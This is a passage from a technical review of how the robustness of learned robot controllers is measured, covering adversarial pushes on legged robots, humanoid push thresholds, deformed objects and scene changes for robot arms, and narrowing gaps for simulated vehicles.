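The simpler policy walks blind, using only its joints and balance sensors. In simulation it had to walk forward at 0.4 m/s on flat ground while the adversary pushed its body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. That is about a fifth of the weight of a 50 kg robot. For comparison, Shi and colleagues also ran four standard push tests on the policy, with the same limit on force:

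- a constant push chosen at random;
- a random push that changes every two seconds;
- a push at full force whose direction changes at random every two seconds;
- a random knock that lasts 0.2 s.

None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

With no falls in 1,000 trials, we can be 95% confident that a given random test topples the robot in fewer than 0.3% of runs. An engineer might reasonably have called the robot safe against pushes of 100 N. The comparison does not separate the effect of the adversary's timing from that of its intelligence, because three of the four tests hold each push for at least two seconds, while the adversary can change its push as often as the policy acts. The adversary also had a whole course of training to find a weakness. Still, the tests were meant to reveal whether a 100 N push could topple the robot, and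 they failed to show that it could.

With the adversary's full reward, training settled after 240 rounds. Training took 650 rounds without the bonuses for tilting and shaking the robot, and 720 rounds without the bonus for overloading its motors, but the adversary still learned to topple the robot in both cases. It never learned to do so without the constant penalty for leaving the robot standing.

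### People against the adversary

Engineers often look for weaknesses by pushing a robot themselves, so Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simpler policy in simulation. The volunteers used joysticks to push the robot with up to 100 N per axis and to override its sideways and turning commands. After learning the controls, each had five minutes to make the robot fall, and only three succeeded.

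To make the comparison with the volunteers fairer, the researchers trained an adversary that received no data on the robot's joints and could change its output only five times a second. It still toppled the robot after an average of 1.4 s, compared with 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 s for the three volunteers who succeeded. The robot also fell harder, rolling at 5.0 radians per second, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 for the volunteers.

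In more than eight hours of attempts, volunteers who know robots succeeded three times. They would presumably have done better with more practice, so the result is better evidence of what a quick manual test can find than of what an expert could find in a month.

### The stronger policy

The second policy was much harder to topple. A team called CERBERUS had used it in winning the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American robotics contest in tunnels and caves, and it rarely fell in the field. It scans the ground ahead and remembers what it has recently sensed. Shi and colleagues gave the adversary three kinds of disturbance:

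| Disturbance | Limit |
|---|---|
| False velocity commands | 0.5 m/s forwards or sideways, 0.5 radians per second turning |
| Error in the robot's estimate of its own orientation | 3 degrees about each axis |
| Forces on the feet | 15 N |

Each could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 s, so going from zero to that maximum took at least 0.2 s.

No single kind of disturbance toppled the robot within these limits, but any two together did, as did all three. Testing gain and phase margins separately can likewise miss failures that occur when gain and phase change together.

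The researchers tested the real robot with only false commands and orientation errors, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance on flat ground, as it had in simulation. The researchers stopped the real runs before the robot hit the floor, to protect it. When they scaled the orientation errors down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up both in simulation and in reality.

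The nearest failure is therefore at most 3 degrees away when combined with commands of up to 0.5 m/s. It could still be within 2 degrees, because the researchers only shrank an existing attack to that limit, and an adversary trained within it might find one that works. The agreement between simulation and reality is still encouraging, since most distances to failure come from simulation alone.

Uneven ground gave the adversary more ways to make the robot fall. On simulated stairs, it first turned the robot towards the edge, then used the drop to make the robot fall. On flat ground, it attacked at once without turning the robot. The distance to the nearest failure measured on a flat floor may therefore be an overestimate for a robot that also climbs stairs.

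Attacks can also make robots with hand-designed controllers fall. In simulation, the same kind of attack on commands and orientation toppled a Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot, whose predictive controller used a model to plan and had no learned policy.

### What retraining changed

Shi and colleagues then used the adversary to improve the stronger policy. They trained it further in simulation, where each run had a 5% chance of containing the adversary's attacks instead of the usual random disturbances. They kept this chance low because an adversary that makes most robots fall can teach the policy to be overcautious.

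New adversaries, trained against the improved policy, failed to topple the robot with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, either in simulation or in reality. The robot also stayed up when an operator added pushes by hand. The researchers chose 5 degrees as the largest realistic error, so we don't know how large an error would make the improved policy fail.

This did little harm to ordinary walking. Across flat ground, rough ground, stairs and random stones, the average error in following speed commands changed by between −0.006 and +0.008 m/s. The average joint torque rose by at most 0.42 newton metres, and on rough ground it fell by 1.76. The trade-off between noise rejection and margins in Doyle's LQG example is hard to see in these two measures.

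A separate experiment compared three versions of a policy that can sense the terrain. The first was trained without random pushes, the second was trained with random pushes of up to 100 N that changed five times a second, and the third was the second version trained further against an adversary. For each version, the researchers shrank the limit, as described earlier, to find the smallest value at which an adversary still toppled the robot.

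The smallest failing limit varied with the terrain. The version trained without pushes did worst, the version trained with random pushes did better, and the version trained against the adversary did best, with a marked improvement on difficult, uneven ground. An adversary limited to 100 N still toppled the version trained with random pushes of that size. Some of the third version's improvement may come from its longer training.

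Retraining mainly fixes the weakness that the adversary has found. In one test, the simpler policy had been trained only with pushes that were mostly forwards or backwards, so it was vulnerable to sideways pushes in both directions. The first adversary toppled it by pushing it to the left. After retraining, it resisted those pushes, but a second adversary soon found that pushes to the right still toppled it. It coped well with both only after a second round of retraining. Measuring the distance after the first round with only leftward pushes would have shown a large improvement, even though the nearest failure had hardly moved.

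### Push thresholds for humanoids

Tests of two-legged robots mostly use simpler disturbances. The 2025 sweep in *HAFO* gives the smallest force that caused a failure in each of eight directions. *ADP*, from July 2026, gives a push size at which the robot usually stays up.

The robot in *ADP* is a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Each push comes from the left, right, front or back and instantly changes the speed of the robot's body. A run counts as a fall if the torso touches something, or if the body drops below 0.30 m or tilts by more than about 53 degrees. *ADP* reports the largest impulse (the robot's mass times the change in speed) at which the robot stays up in more than 80% of runs, averaged over the four directions.

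They compare four ways to train the policy. The first rewards it only for doing its task. The second also rewards it for matching the momentum and contact forces of reference walks. In the other two, a second neural network learns to distinguish the policy's walking from the reference walks, and the policy earns a reward when that network can't. This is called adversarial training because the policy is trained against the second network, and it doesn't involve trying to make the robot fall.

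| Training | Success after a push of 3.0 m/s | Reported 80% threshold (newton-seconds) | Same threshold as a change in speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 5.5% | 49.5 | 1.5 |
| Direct matching of momentum and forces | 14.1% | 66.0 | 2.0 |
| Network compares joint movements | 73.4% | 99.0 | 3.0 |
| Network compares momentum and forces | 91.4% | 115.5 | 3.5 |

The new method (last row) clearly beats the others at 3.0 m/s. It also recovers in 2.5 s on average, compared with 4.8 s for the next best. That average includes a fixed penalty for each fall, so it partly reflects the success rate.

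The thresholds are much less precise. The tests used pushes in steps of 0.5 m/s, or 16.5 newton-seconds, so the reported lead of 16.7% over the next-best method is a single step. If both thresholds are right as reported, the true lead could be anything from almost nothing to about 33%. The next-best method's threshold, in the third row, also doesn't fit the definition. It is given as a push of 3.0 m/s, at which that policy succeeded in only 73.4% of runs, not 80%. The two figures might come from separate batches of runs. If we use the 73.4%, that policy's threshold can be no higher than the next step down, 82.5 newton-seconds, and the lead grows to at least 40%.

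Averaging over directions obscures the nearest failure more than the coarse steps do. A robot that survives every push from three directions needs to survive only a little over 20% of those from the fourth to pass the 80% mark. Its nearest failure would be a push from that fourth direction, well below the reported threshold. The hardware tests in *ADP* don't establish where the nearest failure lies, since people pushed the real robot by hand and *ADP* presents the results as a demonstration.

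These studies use the word "robustness" for quite different measurements:

| Test | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| Largest survivable steps and pushes in Jin and colleagues | Smallest failing disturbance in two opposite directions, added together |
| Standard push tests in Shi and colleagues | Failure rate at a fixed limit |
| Adversary with a shrinking limit in Shi and colleagues | Smallest limit at which that adversary succeeds |
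| Push of 3.0 m/s in *ADP* | Success rate at a fixed size |
| 80% threshold in *ADP* | Largest tested push with an average success rate above 80% |

Only the first and third look for the edge of the failure set. The test with the 80% threshold falls between the two approaches, because it varies the size of the push but allows one fall in five. We can't tell from these numbers whether the quadruped or the humanoid is harder to push over, because the units differ. A limit of 100 N doesn't include how long the push lasts, while an impulse combines force and duration.

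### Does anything in nature behave like the adversary?

The adversary uses information about which foot the robot is standing on to push at the worst moment, whereas gusts of wind aren't timed to the robot's steps. One could object that a failure found in this way will never happen outside a laboratory, so engineers don't need to train the robot against it.

To address this objection, Shi and colleagues penalised abrupt attacks and based their limits on the attacks on experience with robots in the field. They also compared the robot's estimate of its orientation with motion-capture measurements as it walked on flat ground indoors. The error peaked at almost 3 degrees, and such errors tend to grow on uneven or slippery ground. Errors as large as those that toppled the robot therefore occur in practice. They conclude that the risk of such a failure in operation is not negligible.

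The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. They show that the size of the errors is realistic, but toppling the robot also required a particular sequence of errors, combined with false commands that helped push it toward a fall. How often this happens by accident is unknown, but random noise seldom points in a harmful direction and the policy has a good record in the field, which both suggest that it is rare.

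Still, I think the objection is weaker than it looks, because many natural disturbances respond to the robot's movements. A loose load swings in time with its steps, and a mattress pushes back where it treads. The error in its orientation estimate comes partly from its own movements. A person steering the robot sees it drift to one side and corrects, perhaps too late. None of these disturbances is designed to topple the robot, but each forms a feedback loop with it, and such a loop can build up a disturbance as steadily as an adversary would. Control engineers have long allowed for this with the block Δ, which responds to signals from the closed loop.

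The adversary that competed with the volunteers toppled the robot running the simpler policy in under two seconds, even though it could not observe the joints and acted only five times a second. A disturbance therefore doesn't need perfect information or split-second timing to be dangerous, although this adversary had learned how to use its limited observations. Nobody has shown the same for the stronger policy.

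Better evidence comes from disturbances that no adversary designed. Shi and colleagues tested the original and retrained versions of the stronger policy on a slippery wet whiteboard and a soft mattress while disturbing the robot. The robot quickly lost its balance with the original policy but recovered with the retrained one. This suggests that at least some of the weaknesses the adversary found also matter outside its attacks. But the demonstrations didn't include a count of falls, so they can't show how much retraining helped.

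The objection hardly applies to a deliberate attack. Someone who has broken into the robot's navigation software could send it false commands while watching how it moves, and might be able to read its sensors too. The smallest disturbance that makes a robot fail is probably a pessimistic guide to its robustness if it only has to cope with floors, weather and clumsy operators. Engineers could find out how pessimistic by recording the errors and pushes that robots meet in daily use, then checking how often these come close to one of the adversary's sequences.

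## What have tests on robot arms and vehicles found?

Robot arms and vehicles often fail because an object has a different shape or the scene looks different. These changes have no obvious unit, unlike a push on a walking robot, which can be measured in newtons.

Many recent tests of robot arms concern vision-language-action models. These policies take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate", and produce the arm's next movement. Developers usually start with a large model already trained on text and images, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. OpenVLA, an open model that many researchers test, learned from more than 970,000 such recordings (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *LIBERO-Plus*). *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes each action as seven numbers: three for how far the hand moves, three for how far it turns,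 and one for the gripper.

### How large is a change in shape, light or view?

For friction and delay, the main difficulty in measuring distance is choosing the units. But an image or the surface of an object takes thousands of numbers to describe, and most ways of changing them correspond to nothing that could happen to a robot. Adding up the changes is also a poor measure, because a small shift of the camera alters almost every pixel even though nothing in the scene has moved. In the battery-insertion test from the first section, brightening altered the images far more than blurring did but caused far less harm.

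Researchers therefore usually measure how much the scene changed, not how much the image changed. A camera moves by some distance and turns by some angle, while a lamp has a position, a spread and an intensity. An engineer can choose a unit for each, as for friction and delay, but angles can be hard to combine. Liu and colleagues describe an object's orientation by three angles, and the Euclidean norm of these angles can overstate a change. For example, turning an object by 90 degrees about each of three fixed perpendicular axes in turn has the same effect as a single 90-degree turn, but the norm is 156 degrees. A better measure is the angle of the single turn that gives the same orientation. Such a turn always exists and never needs to exceed 180 degrees.

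Shapes are harder. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, represent an object as a mesh of triangles and choose a few handle points on its surface. A program moves the handle points, keeps certain other points fixed, and bends the rest of the surface smoothly to fit. The size of the deformation is the average distance that the handle points move:

size = (‖*d*₁‖ + ‖*d*₂‖ + … + ‖*d*ₘ‖) / *m*

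where *m* is the number of handle points and each *d* is the displacement of one of them. The user can cap this size. If a proposed shape exceeds the cap, the program scales all the displacements down by the same factor.

This measures the distance between shapes in millimetres, but the result depends on the choice of handle points. Moving one of five handle points by 5 mm gives a distance of 1 mm, as does moving all five by 1 mm, though the first makes a bump and the second may hardly alter the grip. If the engineer adds five more handle points that stay still, the distance for the bump falls to 0.5 mm.

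Goel and colleagues also report how much more complex a shape has become, calculated from the angles around each corner of its mesh. This works as a check that an object still looks plausible, but not as a distance to failure, because it ignores changes in size. Enlarging an object evenly changes none of its angles, so a plug 10% too big for its socket would count as unchanged.

### The worst case within a fixed range

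In each of ten rounds, Goel and colleagues' program deforms the object in ten ways, simulates the policy with every version, and starts the next round from the shapes with the lowest success rates. Goel and colleagues then 3D-printed two of the deformed shapes, both versions of a USB plug, and had a real arm try to insert each one 40 times. The arm succeeded in 90% of trials with the normal plug, but in 22.5% and 55% with the deformed ones.

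The policy in this test, which is not a vision-language-action model, receives the positions of the arm and the socket but nothing about the shape of the plug, so it cannot detect that the plug is different. In the failure that Goel and colleagues illustrate, the plug turns in the gripper when it touches the socket. They also tested a policy that plans grasps from depth images, with 20 trials per object. Its success rate fell from 80% to 30% when the mustard bottle was deformed and from 90% to 35% when the screwdriver was deformed.

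These real trials are better evidence than the simulated search results, which luck exaggerates. The grasping search scores each of 100 shapes on 64 simulated attempts and reports the lowest score. If every shape had a true success rate of 50%, the lowest score would typically be about 34%. The printed plugs' results came from fresh trials and were close to the simulated ones of 25% and 45%.

Retraining the policy in simulation on one deformed plug raised the real arm's success with that plug to 90%. Retraining a separate copy on the other deformed plug raised success with that plug to 82.5%. With the normal plug, the two retrained policies succeeded in 85% and 95% of real trials, but 40 trials are too few to distinguish these rates from the original 90%. In simulation, the first policy's success with the normal plug fell from 96% to 87.5%. Goel and colleagues don't report testing a policy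 retrained on one deformed plug with the other, so we don't know whether retraining moved the nearest failure farther away or only removed one failure. One reason for caution is that the quadruped that learned to resist pushes to the left still fell when pushed to the right.

The search looks for the lowest success rate, so it does not identify the smallest deformation that causes failure. Capping the size of the deformation brings the result closer to that minimum. With a cap, the worst shapes still reduced the grasping policy's success rate by an average of 58% relative to normal, compared with 76% without one. An engineer could lower the cap until the search no longer found a failure, as Shi and colleagues did with the force on their quadruped. The smallest failing deformation found would then be an upper bound on the distance to the nearest failure.

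Liu and colleagues search for worst-case conditions for vision-language-action models on the simulated LIBERO tasks. They vary an object's orientation, a lamp's position, spread and intensity, or where an everyday picture lies on the table. CMA-ES, the evolutionary search from the two-layer method, proposes ten candidate variations in each of 50 rounds. Each candidate's score is based on how much the policy's actions differ from normal, with a large bonus if the task fails. The bonus is necessary because a policy may act differently and still succeed.

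One of the strongest models tested, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, normally fails in 4% of runs. The table shows its failure rate under each kind of change, averaged over four groups of tasks.

| What changes | Chosen at random | Found by search | Found by search, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation of an object | 35% | 86% | 57% |
| Lamp | 5% | 12% | 6% |
| Picture on the table | 12% | 46% | 24% |

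The ranges tested for lighting and object orientation aren't comparable, so the results don't show that π0.5 is much more robust to lighting than to turned objects. Objects could take any orientation, while the researchers limited the lamp so that it never left the image too bright or too dark to use. Some orientations may also make a task impossible for any controller. For example, nobody can put something into an upside-down bowl, so some of the 86% may not be due to the policy.

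Liu and colleagues also tested how concentrated the failures are. On one group of tasks, π0.5 failed in 98% of runs when orientations were drawn from close around the worst one. When the draws were spread ten times as widely, the failure rate fell to 18%, the same as for random orientations. These rates indicate how wide the failing region is, not how far it is from the normal orientation. None of these results give the smallest change that causes failure, because the search did not favor a turn of 20 degrees over one of 170. Limiting the turn to a maximum angle and gradually lowering that limit would find it.

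### Average success over thousands of changes

Fei and colleagues tested ten models on a broader benchmark of 10,030 altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. It covers seven kinds of change: the camera, the arm's starting posture, the layout of the objects, the lighting, the background, image noise and the wording of the instruction. The table gives the success rates of two of the models.

| Model | Normal tasks | Camera | Starting posture | Lighting | Background |
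|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% | 93.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 85.0% | 81.4% |

Models that score almost the same on the normal tasks can thus perform very differently once the camera moves. Much of OpenVLA-OFT's advantage comes from a camera on the arm's wrist, since a version without one succeeded in only 10.4% of the tasks with a changed camera. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores may not reflect how current models perform.

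The benchmark sorts its tasks into five levels of difficulty based only on how many of four chosen models solved each task, so the levels don't measure distance. Level 1 contains the tasks that all four solved, and level 5 contains those that none solved. Success for these four models therefore has to fall from level to level, whatever the size of the changes. Fei and colleagues had also removed tasks that all or most models solved, which lowers the averages.

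They do give the physical ranges. For example, the camera moves around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. An average success rate over such a range doesn't show where the nearest failure is. If the tests were spread evenly over these angles, a success rate of 60% could come from a policy that always works up to 51 degrees and never beyond, or from one that fails in 40% of tests at every angle, including 15 degrees. Plotting success against the angle would distinguish the two policies, but it couldn't reveal a failure at less than 15 degrees.

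The results for reworded instructions show that a large distance to failure can be meaningless. Rewording hurt most models much less than moving the camera did. But when the researchers deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models usually fetched the original object. If a policy ignores the instruction, no rewording can make it fail, so its distance to failure in wording is unlimited. Changing a single noun makes the same policy fail if it is required to fetch the object that the instruction names.

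Fei and colleagues also tested changes in pairs, with 2,000 runs for each combination. If one change leaves 80% of the original success rate and another leaves 50%, we might expect both together to leave 40%. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than this rule predicts.

Training on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes raised one model's overall success rate on the benchmark from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its success rate with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its success rate with a changed starting posture, which the training data did not vary, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

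### Searching where a policy only sometimes fails

In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for scenes where a policy sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds, because a scene where it always fails may be impossible to complete and provides no successful run to learn from. They vary 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, camera and lamp, and the colours of the table and reflections. If a proposed scene no longer fits the instruction, for instance because the bowl is no longer next to the plate, a program moves the objects as little as needed to correct this.

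The search also rewards variety, which stops it from returning hundreds of versions of one failure. It sorts scenes into a grid, where scenes that produce similar activity in the policy's neural network at the start of a run share a cell. A scene scores high if the policy often fails in it or if its cell contains few failures so far.

Each search used 3,200 simulated runs, four in each of 800 scenes, and the method found hundreds of scenes that each of three models solved only some of the time. Four runs are very few for identifying such scenes. On the normal tasks, π0.5 succeeds 98.4% of the time. At that rate, it would fail at least one of four runs in about 6% of scenes by chance alone. In a scene where it fails 90% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing all four runs, and the search then discards the scene.

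Sampling the whole permitted range evenly worked badly. For π0-FAST, the weakest of the three models, it produced no scene with both successes and failures, because the model failed consistently. This model usually fails far from the normal scene, so the scenes where it only sometimes fails must be a small part of the range, as they were for the robot arm in ROBOGATE.

Zhao and colleagues retrained each model on its own successful runs in the scenes they had found. In the scenes they held back for testing, π0.5's success rate rose from 38% to 82%, while on the normal tasks it fell from 98.4% to 95.6%. In scenes from a search that only maximised failures, π0.5's success rate rose from 55% to 58%, and OpenVLA-OFT's rose from 46% to 76%. Whether retraining carries over to failures from another search therefore depends on the model.

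A policy may succeed half the time in a very unusual scene, so a scene at the edge of its ability can be far from the normal scene. However, every scene in this search is a list of 25 numbers, so an engineer could choose a unit for each number and pick out the failing scene nearest to normal. If more runs confirmed that the policy is unreliable there, the distance to that scene would give an upper bound on the distance to failure with little extra work.

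*Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) uses "failure boundary" differently, to mean the moment in a run after which the policy can no longer recover. For example, an arm may still pick up a block it has knocked slightly sideways, but not one it has dropped out of reach. This boundary resembles the edge of a region of attraction, except that recovery means completing the task rather than returning to rest.

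One method divides each task into phases, such as grasping and placing, and uses exact scene data from the simulator to identify the phase a failed run reached. Training then discourages what the policy did in the phase where it failed and rewards what it did in the phases it completed. To check whether the method identifies the right phase, researchers restarted 192 failed runs from intermediate points and found the point after which the policy no longer recovered. The method picked the correct phase in 78% of runs, compared with 46% for a measure based on distance to the goal.

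On a real arm, with 30 runs for each of three tasks, the trained version of π0.5 succeeded in 84% of runs under normal conditions and in 72% with a different tablecloth and background, dimmer light from one side and objects in random positions. Before this training, the rates were 57% and 41%. A standard reinforcement learning method reached 81% and 68%, too close to tell the two methods apart with 90 runs per condition. These results show a gain in robustness but don't measure the distance to the nearest failure, because all the changes were made together, at only one size.

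### Narrowing a gap until the vehicle fails

*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) comes closest to measuring the distance to failure. It varies one measured quantity step by step to find the point where behaviour changes. In its clearest test, a simulated car has to drive between two parked cars. The gap shrinks over 12 steps from 3.64 m to nothing, and each driving policy gets three runs at each width. The car is 1.84 m wide but needs 2.30 m with mirrors and some clearance, so four of the gaps count as blocked.

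At each width, they record how often the policy attempts the gap and how often it gets through without touching anything. They fit an S-shaped curve to each rate and report the width at which the curve crosses one half, with an uncertainty interval. If every success lies on one side of every failure, they instead report the two neighbouring widths between which the outcome changes.

The table shows six of the seven policies. The expert is a hand-written controller that reads obstacle positions from the simulator. The third column uses the widest gap as the nominal condition.

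| Policy | Gap passed cleanly in half of runs (m) | Narrowing tolerated (m) | Stops at blocked gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 2.51 | 1.13 | 11 of 12 |
| TF++ | 2.79 | 0.85 | 12 of 12 |
| TFv6 | 2.84 | 0.80 | 12 of 12 |
| BridgeDrive | 2.90 | 0.74 | 0 of 12 |
| Expert | 3.14 | 0.50 | 12 of 12 |
| SimLingo | 3.38 | 0.26 | 0 of 12 |

The third column is the distance to failure if the requirement is to pass the gap cleanly. The middle of the ranking is uncertain, since TFv6's boundary could lie anywhere from 2.59 to 3.14 m, but the choice of requirement affects the ranking more. The expert fails at 3.14 m only because it stops and waits. If only a collision counts as a failure, the expert does not fail at any width, even with the gap fully closed, and moves from second-last to first. SimLingo stays last because it drives on and hits the parked cars. BridgeDrive also hits them, and in one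 run it pushed a parked car 55 m.

The usual driving score hides this difference. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other offences, so a policy can raise its score by forcing its way through. At the blocked gaps, SimLingo scored 52.2 on average, while the policies that always stopped there scored between 37.8 and 40.6.

The ranking of the policies also depends on what forms the gap. When Bulat and colleagues replaced the parked cars with street barriers on one side and a vending machine on the other, SimLingo passed cleanly through gaps as narrow as 2.44 m, the narrowest of any policy. HiP-AD, which had fitted through the narrowest gap between parked cars of any policy in the table, became the worst and needed 2.85 m. Both tests measure the deviation in metres of free width, but neither result predicts the other. In a further test, 14 objects each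 stuck out half a metre into the road. TFv6 refused to pass the vending machine and the plastic chair in two of three runs each, but passed the other 12 objects every time. There were few runs, but they suggest that an obstacle's appearance can affect whether a policy passes it, even when its size and position don't.

Sometimes no single boundary separates success from failure. With a vending machine and two bins beside the road, TFv6 refused to pass in 20 of 36 runs, including in the mildest arrangement, where nothing stuck out into the lane. The only arrangement it passed in every run was the one that stuck out farthest. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, it collided at both short and long gaps between cars. The fitted boundary was 2.87 s, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.6 s, so the estimate is too imprecise to be much use. For such a policy, an engineer has to search for the nearest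 failure directly, because a fitted curve that assumes steady improvement will hide it by averaging.

Bulat and colleagues used the same method on a simulated warehouse robot, which is at most 0.49 m wide. They narrowed an aisle from 2.5 m until it closed, with five runs at each width. The robot passed cleanly between two plain slabs down to a width of about 0.9 m, but it needed about 2.25 m between pushcarts and pallets. It therefore tolerated about 1.6 m of narrowing with the slabs and only about 0.25 m with the pushcarts and pallets.

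When stacks of cartons formed the gap, the robot was so cautious that it passed cleanly in only 11 of the 35 runs where it could fit, but it stopped in all 15 runs where it couldn't. It touched the cartons in only one of these 50 runs. After the researchers retrained the whole policy on the other two kinds of obstacle, the robot passed cleanly in all 35 runs where it could fit and hit the cartons in all 15 where it couldn't. Retraining therefore increased the robot's distance to failure if failure means not getting through, but decreased it if failure means a collision.

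All these boundaries come from simulation, and the driving simulator's results can vary even when the settings don't. Five runs of one scene with the same settings gave two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. Three runs per width are enough to find a sharp boundary but can easily miss a collision that happens once in 20 runs. Testing all seven driving policies already takes about 220 hours on one graphics card, so adding more runs would take much longer.

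### Do learned world models fail in the same place?

World models, which learn to predict the results of a robot's actions, could save testers from building every scene by hand. *WorldFailBench* compared seven of them with conventional simulators, using its pairs of nearby conditions between which a policy's success rate drops. On tasks for two-armed robots, the world models predicted too small a change in 95.2% of cases. In one example, a clothes-collecting robot's real success rate collapses once the basket has moved far enough, but the world model still predicts a high rate.

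Errors in this direction are dangerous because they make a policy look more robust than it is. Suppose moving the basket by 5 cm cuts a policy's success rate from 90% to 30% in the simulator but only to 70% in the world model. An engineer who sets the failure boundary at 50% success would find it within 5 cm in the simulator but beyond 5 cm in the world model. Relying on the world model, the engineer would report too long a distance to failure.

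The benchmark examines only places where success drops in the simulator, so it could miss failures that a world model wrongly predicts elsewhere. Although its other tests include a real humanoid, its boundary tests use simulators as the reference, so they don't show how well a world model predicts where a physical robot starts to fail. For now, an engineer can use a world model to suggest conditions worth testing, but has to measure the distance to the nearest failure in a simulator or on the robot.
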